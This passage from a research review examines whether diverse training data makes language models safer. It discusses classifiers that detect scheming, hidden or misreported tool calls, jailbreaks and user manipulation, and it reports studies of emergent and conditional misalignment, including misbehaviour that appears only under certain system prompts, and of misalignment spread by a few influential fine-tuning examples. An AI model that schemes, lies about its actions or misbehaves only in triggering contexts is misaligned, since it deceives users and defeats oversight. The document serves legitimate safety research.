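| Kind of failure left out of training | Basic training only | Six separate classifiers, pooled | One classifier trained on all six | Models for which the single classifier did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 29% | 59% | 76% | 6 of 6 |
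| Hidden tool calls | 1% | 13% | 21% | 4 of 6 |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4 of 6 |
| Extreme flattery | 46% | 56% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Lies about tool calls | under 1% | 21% | 16% | 2 of 6 |
| Jailbreaks | 32% | 52% | 47% | 1 of 6 |
| Attempts to control the user | 77% | 87% | 79% | 0 of 6 |
| Average | 27% | 41% | 42% | 19 of 42 |

Training on more kinds of failure raised detection considerably, but on average one classifier trained on all of them performed almost the same as six trained on one each. The clear exception is scheming, where combined training helped every model. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some unfamiliar failures but not reliably, and that developers shouldn't depend on it alone.

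The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single classifier. Each of the six separate classifiers is allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single one is limited to 1%. Lowering a classifier's threshold always lets it catch at least as much, so a comparison at equal false alarm rates would favour varied training more. How much more depends on how often the six classifiers raise the same false alarms, which the paper doesn't report. The unequal limits can't explain all the poor results. For two of the six models, the classifier was worse at spotting attempts to control the user after training on six extra kinds of failure than after the basic training, with the same 1% limit in both cases.

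A safety classifier may need little variety in its training data to do well on more familiar tests. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a classifier trained for 50 rounds on the same 500 examples performed within 3% of one trained on the full dataset. But the 500 examples were a random sample, so they probably included most of the common kinds of harm.

All of these experiments concern recognizing bad behaviour. A model could learn to recognize scheming in a transcript and still scheme, so the results are only weak evidence about how a model itself would behave.

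### Do varied refusals last longer?

Varied training might also make good behaviour more durable. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, which can undo some of that training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* tested whether variety slows the loss of safety training, using its four sets of responses to the same harmful prompts, which range from one fixed refusal to rewrites in ten styles.

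The paper's theory predicts that more varied safety training should make aligned behaviour generalize. It describes a "rebound force" that pulls a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier behaviour. Without the weighting by gradient similarity, the strength of the pull away from safe behaviour depends on Simpson's index, Σ *p*², where *p* is the probability of each possible next token among the model's safe responses. If every refusal continues with the same token, the sum is 1. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is 0.1, and the pull is a tenth as strong.

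Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B were first trained on one of the four datasets, then on either harmful answers or Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset unrelated to safety. In the first stage, models with more varied safety training gave safe responses more often. In the second, models with narrower safety training lost their safety faster, even when they started with the same rate of safe responses. This happened with both Alpaca and the harmful answers, so refusals learned from narrow training may be fragile even under harmless fine-tuning.

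Replacing a fixed refusal with a model's own safe replies adds variety, but it also makes the responses longer and more relevant to the prompt. Comparing those replies with their rewrites in ten styles better isolates the effect of variety, because the content should stay much the same. If variety of style alone makes safe behaviour last longer, it has some value even when it teaches no new principle.

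The ranking of the four datasets by variety is based only on how the researchers built them, as the paper calculates no diversity index. It presents the results as curves. It also seems to test the models on the same HEx-PHI prompts they were trained on. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how well refusals survive further training, but hardly any about how they carry over to new requests.

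### Variety can spread bad behaviour too

If varied examples help good behaviour to generalize, they might do the same for bad behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and others discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Their main dataset was 6,000 coding answers with security flaws that the assistant doesn't mention. Models trained on all 6,000 became more misaligned than models trained for the same number of steps on only 500 of them. It seems that repeating a few examples taught the models something closer to a habit of writing flawed code, while many different examples taught them a general disposition to do harm.

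Later work complicates this. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. About 45% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, roughly 300, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set, and adding further examples lowered the rate. Most of the effect disappeared only when the data was cut to 1%.

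The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each example contributes to misalignment, mainly by comparing its training gradient with the gradient for misaligned answers to the test questions. They then retrained the model on different selections to check the estimates.

- With the most influential 5% of the examples, up to 60% of answers were misaligned. With a different 5%, only 20% were.
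- Removing the most influential fifth of the dataset lowered the rate from 45% to 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it.
- When the researchers repeated the examples to keep the amount of training constant, the most influential 1%, or about 59 examples, restored most of the misalignment. The least influential 1% had almost no effect.

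So a few dozen well-chosen examples can spread bad behaviour widely. A diversity score wouldn't identify them, because it measures how much examples differ from one another, not how they change the model's behaviour. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, so no measure calculated from the text alone could find them for every model.

The two results may differ because one concerns code and the other advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that datasets of bad medical, sports and financial advice have similar effects to one another, but very different effects from insecure code. Bad career advice is already close to what the test questions cover, so a model that gives it may need fewer examples to generalize.

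Mixing harmless data into a harmful dataset makes it more diverse, but can hide the resulting misalignment rather than remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations, then asked them general questions with and without a system prompt about coding.

| Share of insecure code | System prompt | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
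|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | None | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The models had learned to behave badly in contexts that resembled the insecure code and well elsewhere. In these mixtures, the kind of behaviour and the setting vary together, so the model can predict one from the other. Anthropic's unused tools addressed the same weakness by putting good behaviour into a setting where the model had rarely practised it. In both cases, the important property is whether behaviour and setting vary independently, which counting the kinds of behaviour doesn't measure.

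### Choosing preference pairs for variety

Another way to test the effect of diversity is to select for it. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 259,000 preference pairs from five safety datasets to test whether a small, varied selection could replace the whole pool. Training on a pair makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

They subtract the model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. The result is a list of numbers that indicates roughly the direction in which the pair pushes the model. After some further processing, each pair *i* has a strength *q*_i, and any two pairs have a similarity *s*. The method then looks for a selection with a large determinant, a quantity calculated from the table of strengths and similarities. For two pairs the determinant is

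*q*₁² *q*₂² (1 − *s*²)

If two pairs both have a strength of 1, their score is 1 when they are unrelated, 0.36 when their similarity is 0.8, and 0 when they are duplicates. A selection therefore scores well only if its pairs are both strong and different from one another. The method adds one pair at a time, choosing the one that contributes most, with a small bonus for strength.

The table shows the average share of attacks that failed on four safety benchmarks after training on 10,000 or 30,000 selected pairs. The larger selection is 11.6% of the pool.

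| Selection | Llama-3.2-3B, 10,000 | Llama-3.2-3B, 30,000 | Gemma-3-1B, 10,000 | Gemma-3-1B, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.0% | 81.1% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| Strength only | 90.8% | 96.1% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| Strength and variety | 95.6% | 96.6% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7% | 97.7% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

With 30,000 varied pairs, Llama did almost as well as it did with the full pool, and Gemma did better. The last two selection methods differ mainly in whether they consider variety, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of what variety adds. The estimate is four or five percentage points with 10,000 pairs, but half a point or less with 30,000. That makes sense, since a small selection has less room for redundant examples.

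The strength-only method also combines its scores differently, so this comparison does not isolate the contribution of diversity, although Zhang and colleagues say it does. When they changed the main method to rank by strength alone, the success rate of one attack, AutoDAN, rose from 2.9% to 21.4%. With the strength-only method in the table, it was 3.7% on Llama. The apparent value of diversity therefore depends heavily on which alternative it is compared with.

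Llama still scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, when trained on the full pool (63.8%) than on the varied selection (58.9%). The benchmarks are also fairly similar to the training data, since all four attack tests consist of harmful requests, often disguised. They don't test a change as large as the one from chat to autonomous work with tools.

### Has anyone correlated a diversity index with aligned behaviour?

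The most useful evidence would be a study that used alignment datasets and tested behaviour in situations unlike the training data, but otherwise resembled the studies of instruction tuning and mathematics. As of December 2026, no such study appears to have been published. Kutasov and colleagues vary the data without calculating a diversity index, as does *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Feng and colleagues count kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues maximize a measure of variety but don't test whether it predicts results across datasets.

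The closest published correlation concerns detectors of bad behaviour. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) generated training data by altering a model's internal activity so that its answers showed a chosen trait, such as sycophancy. It trained detectors on texts from 112 versions of this procedure, 28 for each trait, and measured how well the detectors could tell answers with the trait from answers without it. The usual score for such data combines how often the trait appears with how coherent the text is. Its correlation with the detectors' performance was 0.38 for sycophancy but −0.05 for unfaithfulness.

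Adding the variety of word sequences to the score raised these correlations to 0.43 and 0.27. With a diversity term, the correlation was positive for every trait but never exceeded 0.49, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in performance. Diversity accounts for less than that, because the score's other two components also contribute.

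## How could a dataset's makers show that it is diverse?

Nobody has tested whether a diversity index predicts aligned behaviour, so a dataset's makers can't prove that its variety will make a model safer. They can at least show that the data varies in the way they say it does, but few do. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as diverse in *Position* (2024). Only 52.9% of the papers explained why the data needed to be diverse. Almost half (48.5%) offered a trained model's performance as evidence, though performance can also rise because the model has learned a shortcut.

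Zhao and colleagues recommend measurement theory, which social scientists use for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as self-esteem. The dataset's makers define the property, choose something observable to stand for it, and test the measurement. The measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if the result reflects the property they claim to measure.

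Suppose a team has collected 10,000 harmful prompts, paired each with a refusal, and wants to call the dataset diverse. All figures for this dataset and the older one it is compared with are invented.

### Defining the claim

Dataset makers can make the same claim of diversity and mean different things by it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two image datasets that are both described as having diverse weather, though one uses nine weather categories and the other uses three. They also advise against claiming diversity on every axis, since no dataset could achieve it.

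The team therefore writes: "The dataset covers 40 types of harm in fairly even numbers, and each type occurs both in chats and in tasks where the model operates software." This claim is worth testing because it could turn out to be false. It does not cover languages or writing styles.

### Choosing the measures

The obvious choice for types of harm is a diversity profile, which gives the effective number of types at several orders *q*. The team takes its list of harms from another group's published taxonomy, because if it wrote its own list, it could raise its score by drawing finer distinctions. It also calculates order-1 Vendi scores with three embedding models, two that capture meaning and one that captures style. These scores detect similarity that the labels miss.

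Zhao and colleagues recommend using several embeddings, and an experiment on handwritten digits shows why. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, calculated Vendi scores for nine sets of digits, some of which they had thinned, thickened or otherwise altered. The thickened digits scored lowest of the nine when similarity was based on pixels, but highest when it was based on the directions of edges.

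The team compares its dataset with an older one of 4,000 prompts, 160 for each of 25 types. Vendi scores rise with sample size, so the team calculates them on random subsets of 4,000 prompts.

| Measure (all figures invented) | New dataset, as collected | New dataset, near-duplicates removed | Older dataset, same filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | 7,600 | 4,000 |
| Effective types of harm, *q* = 0 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
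| Effective types of harm, *q* = 1 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 25 |
| Effective types of harm, *q* = 2 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 25 |
| Vendi score, meaning model A | 58 | 66 | 81 |
| Vendi score, meaning model B | 41 | 46 | 52 |
| Vendi score, style model | 12 | 12 | 19 |

As collected, the new dataset has four types with 1,000 prompts each, 12 with 300 and 24 with 100. Its profile crosses the older dataset's between *q* = 1 and *q* = 2, so the team could have claimed that the new dataset was more diverse just by choosing a low order. Removing near-duplicates deletes 2,400 prompts, all from the four largest types, leaving 400 in each. The new dataset's profile then lies above the older one's at every order from 0 to 2.

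If the near-duplicates had been spread proportionally across all 40 types, removing them would not have changed the profile. The change in the Vendi score at equal size is therefore a better sign of how much repetition the dataset contained.

### Testing reliability

The effective number of types is only as good as the labels, so two people independently label the same 500 prompts. They agree on 410, or 82%. Some of this agreement could be luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

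κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who assigned types at random, in the dataset's proportions, would agree with probability Σ *p*². This is Simpson's index, which here is 1/29.5, or 3.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.034)/(1 − 0.034) = 0.81, which is high.

High agreement on single prompts doesn't guarantee a stable effective number, because a few consistent errors could create or merge whole types. So the team has a second model relabel every prompt. With the new labels, the effective number at *q* = 1 falls from 33.7 to 31.2, still well above 25.

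Zhao and colleagues note that aiming for agreement among annotators can conflict with diversity if a dataset is meant to include different points of view. For example, people may reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse a borderline request, and discarding every disputed prompt would remove the cases where training matters most.

In a test–retest check, the team generates a second batch with the same instructions and filters, then compares equal-sized samples from the two batches. A large difference would mean that the first result was partly due to chance, or that the source had changed, for instance because a company had updated the model that writes the prompts.

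Vendi scores also vary with the subset. Over 20 random subsets of 4,000, the score under model A has a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance doesn't explain the 15-point gap between the two datasets. (The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because any two subsets of the 7,600 prompts share about half their members.)

### Testing validity

A measure has content validity if it covers everything in the claim. The team's measures lack it because none of them covers settings. Forty types of harm in two settings make 80 combinations, but when the team's prompts are counted, only 46 combinations occur. All 40 types appear in chats, but only six appear in tasks where the model operates software. The second half of the claim is therefore false, and the team must either withdraw it or write prompts for the 34 missing combinations.

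The same count can be used to check discriminant validity, which requires that measures of unrelated properties give unrelated results. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an early dataset of questions about pictures, where a model could get high accuracy on questions beginning "Do you see a" by ignoring the picture and always answering yes. A model could similarly learn from the team's dataset to associate the use of software with six particular harms.

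Another check, which Nguyen and Ploeger call concurrent validity, is whether a measure distinguishes datasets known to differ. The team assembles four sets of 1,000 prompts each, split evenly among 5, 10, 20 or 40 types of harm. Scores from both meaning models rank the four sets correctly, but scores from the style model don't, so they aren't evidence of how varied the harms are.

A score that passes this test may still respond to more than the number of types. Su and colleagues separately varied the number of topics, their balance and their disparity, and none of the 21 measures they tested tracked just one. For the number of topics, they recommend nearest-neighbour distance or the total length of the shortest network that links all the examples. For balance, they recommend Graph Entropy. These measures are the best options so far on one benchmark of Wikipedia sentences, but they may not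 suit harmful prompts.

### Reading a disagreement

Convergent validity requires different measures of the same property to agree, but here they seem not to. The new dataset has more effective types of harm than the older one (33.7 compared with 25) but a lower Vendi score under both meaning models.

One possible reason is wording. To test this, the team has a model reduce every prompt to one plain sentence, much as *TRIDENT* did, and embeds those sentences instead. Under model A, the new dataset now scores 60 and the older one 70. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 10, so wording explains perhaps a third of it.

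The team then scores 100 prompts from each type separately, again using the plain sentences. The average is 11 for the new dataset and 19 for the older one. This largely resolves the disagreement, because the new dataset covers more types of harm but its requests within each type are more alike. Both measures are valid, but averaging them would hide this pattern.

The team can now claim to cover more types of harm, but it should also report that the examples within each type are less varied. The new dataset is less likely to leave out a harm entirely, but the older one has more varied examples of each harm it includes, so the better choice depends on which of these matters more to the developer.

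### An experiment to test whether the variety matters

A valid measure of variety could still fail to predict how a model behaves. In the study by Sourget and colleagues, a radiology resident named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest X-rays, yet adding images from a second scanner to the training data led the model to learn a shortcut. Testing whether a measure predicts behavior requires training many models, as Jung and colleagues did for mathematics.

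For refusal datasets, researchers could start from a large pool of prompts that covers 60 types of harm in six settings. They would set aside all prompts involving 20 of the types or two of the settings for testing, and build every training dataset from the rest. If they held out only individual prompts, a model could do well on them by recognizing familiar harms.

Each dataset would have 4,000 examples. In one series, only the number of types would change, from 2 to 40, with the same mix of settings throughout. In another, only the number of settings would change, and in a third, only the number of distinct requests behind the 4,000 wordings would change. The researchers would choose at random which types or settings each dataset includes. Otherwise, an improvement due to one lucky choice, such as a type that closely resembles a held-out harm, could be mistaken for a benefit of variety.

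The makers need to control response quality just as strictly, because experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that its effect could easily hide any effect of variety. They should have one model write all the responses by the same procedure, and graders who don't know which dataset a response belongs to should confirm that quality and length are similar across datasets.

The researchers would also train models on random draws from the pool, a baseline that Pandia and colleagues found hard to beat. A measure that can't improve on random draws has little practical value. The researchers would test every model on held-out harms in familiar settings, familiar harms in held-out settings, and cases where both were held out. They would also test it on harmless requests that look dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise seem perfectly safe.

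Finally, before training anything, the researchers would publish their choice of measure, including the order *q* and the embedding model, along with their planned analysis. Suppose they tried 12 measures on ten datasets, and none was actually related to performance. A correlation beyond ±0.63 would count as significant at the usual 5% level. If the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would reach that threshold is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Real measures are correlated with each other, which lowers the chance somewhat, but the measure with the strongest result will still tend to seem more closely related to performance than it is.

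### How many datasets does it take?

A correlation from a few datasets is very uncertain. The standard way to calculate a 95% interval, due to the statistician R. A. Fisher, converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* independent datasets. A correlation of 0.6 gives *z* = 0.693. With ten datasets the standard error is 1/√7 = 0.378, so the interval for *z* is 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or −0.05 to 1.43. Converting back gives correlations from −0.05 to 0.89.

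| Independent datasets | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With only ten datasets, researchers can't rule out that the measure predicts nothing. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation from zero, they need about 20 datasets if the correlation is 0.6 and about 85 if it is 0.3. Showing that one measure predicts better than another can take even more, because the two measures' confidence intervals often overlap.

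These figures assume that every dataset is separate evidence, which is not true of datasets built by the same method. Three runs of one selection method usually produce datasets with nearly the same diversity and models with nearly the same performance, so they provide little more evidence than a single run. The datasets may also share some other feature, such as long responses, that is the real cause of their good results, and further runs would probably produce datasets with that feature too.

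The LLaMA datasets in the NovelSum study came from only 20 selection settings, 15 of which Yang and colleagues ran three times. The three QDIT runs used the same 10,000 examples and differed only in the random seed for training. If we count each setting once, the Vendi score's Pearson correlation of 0.70 has an interval of 0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to rank it against most of the other measures. NovelSum's correlation of 0.98 is still impressive, with an interval of 0.95 to 0.99. But even 20 overstates the number of independent settings, because eight of them duplicate examples and differ only in how many times they repeat them.

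Datasets can also overlap directly. Some of the 300 that Jung and colleagues used were mixtures of others in the same study. A new experiment could avoid much of this by drawing fresh examples for each dataset and randomly assigning its level of variety. If it uses several runs of a method, it should average them, or calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole methods instead of single datasets. Training several models on one dataset makes that dataset's result more precise, but doesn't increase *n*.

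### When the measure becomes the target

Once developers select data to raise a diversity score, the score may stop reflecting diversity. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows this with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Spreading the points out evenly gives an average distance between them of 0.71. Stacking four in each corner raises the average to 0.91, the highest possible value, but leaves only four distinct points. A developer who maximized the average distance between prompts could similarly end up with many copies of a few extreme ones.

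Measures based on nearest neighbours don't have this problem when used as targets, because raising them pushes the closest points apart. But they handle duplicates badly, so they are unreliable for comparing finished datasets. A dataset with fifteen copies of one point and a single different point scores higher than one with eight well-spread points that each appear twice. So the best measure for selecting data may not be the best one for reporting its diversity.

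Mironov and Prokhorenkova argue that a good measure of diversity should rise whenever two examples become less similar, penalize duplicates, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three conditions. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

Results from training are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that a filter that skips examples too similar to those already chosen gave a higher Vendi score than random selection for both LLaMA and Qwen. Compared with random selection, the filter improved Qwen's performance but worsened LLaMA's. Selecting for NovelSum did help LLaMA, but Lee and colleagues gained little from raising G-Vendi.

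Added variety can also stop helping as a dataset grows. Jung and colleagues compared ways of generating math problems and found that adding personas worked best for datasets of fewer than about 5,000 problems. Beyond that size, the advantage disappeared, and performance levelled off at about what the same generator achieved without personas.

These results, like Nguyen and Ploeger's warning about quality and relevance, are a reason to be cautious about selecting data, but not to avoid it. A team that selects data with one measure should say so and use a different measure as evidence of diversity, because a high score on the measure it optimized shows only that the selection procedure worked.

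### Can a small team afford this?

Zhao and colleagues concede that documenting a dataset takes a lot of work, which the field undervalues. Only 40 of the 135 papers they reviewed had a dataset as their main contribution, and the rest had little space to describe data collection. Asking for more documentation could favour large companies, which can afford the staff.

The computation is quick. Yang and colleagues embedded 396,000 examples in under two hours on eight GPUs, or about three minutes per 10,000. Calculating NovelSum for 10,000 examples then took ten seconds on one GPU. *emb-diversity* (2026), a free Python tool, includes 22 embedding-based measures, so a team doesn't have to write its own code. The labelling check takes more human time. At half a minute per prompt, two people would each need about four hours to label 500.

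The validation experiment is much more expensive. Each model in the NovelSum study took about an hour to train on eight GPUs, so 50 models would need about 400 GPU-hours, and Yang and colleagues also spent around $1,000 on grading by GPT-4. Smaller models need less computing, and Jung and colleagues used only one GPU for each of their main training runs. A small team doesn't need to repeat the experiment for every dataset it releases, because the experiment tests the measure. One well-funded group could run it and publish the results for everyone who uses that measure on similar data.
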